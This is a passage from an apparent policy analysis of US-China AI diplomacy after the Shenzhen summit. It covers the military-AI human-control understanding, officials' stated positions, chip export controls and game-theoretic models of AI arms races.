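None of these limits how capable an AI system either country may build, how much computing it may use or how quickly it may advance. The understanding on military use comes closest, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding also leaves open what counts as a major operation and how much a person must do. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds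 is involved in some sense. Since the order to attack comes from inside a military headquarters, an outsider could hardly tell a human decision from an automatic one.

Agreements to talk and notify can still be useful. If one country's AI system accidentally causes damage abroad, a prompt warning could keep a rival from treating the accident as an attack. Such agreements are also easy to sign because neither side gives up much. In 1963 the superpowers agreed to set up a hotline about six weeks before they signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but the hotline did not lead to the negotiations on testing, which had begun years earlier.

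#### What each government says it wants

The American government presents the talks as compatible with winning. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). After Shenzhen he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that China was probably many years behind in chips.

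These statements describe a leader with high enmity and confidence in its position. In the first table of this section, a leader with e = 1 and an 80% chance of winning would refuse equal terms unless it thought the race was at least 38% likely to end in disaster. Bessent has given no such figures, and officials have political reasons to sound confident. But a government that believed what he says would have little interest in an equal limit and much more in a channel for warnings.

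Trump's position is less clear. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but added that people had to watch it carefully. The same week, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cited a Fox News report that Trump had said both he and Xi wanted regulations. He may have meant national rules, which each government could adopt without the other's consent.

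Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That is a stronger endorsement of cooperation than Trump's, but a country that is behind in the race would be expected to say it whether or not it was sincere. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, both the normal and the very tough state say "dove", so the message doesn't distinguish them. Xi's statement also doesn't show what limits or inspections China would accept.

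American policy on chips is close to the reverse of the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips and asks for nothing specific in return for relaxing the rules. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China objected. The restrictions may preserve the American lead and could be traded away later. They also give China a reason to develop its own chips, which would be harder to count.

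The talks involve a small version of the transparency-security trade-off. Former American officials told the *South China Morning Post* that the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That may help persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session. Neither government appears to have announced a result by the start of December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.
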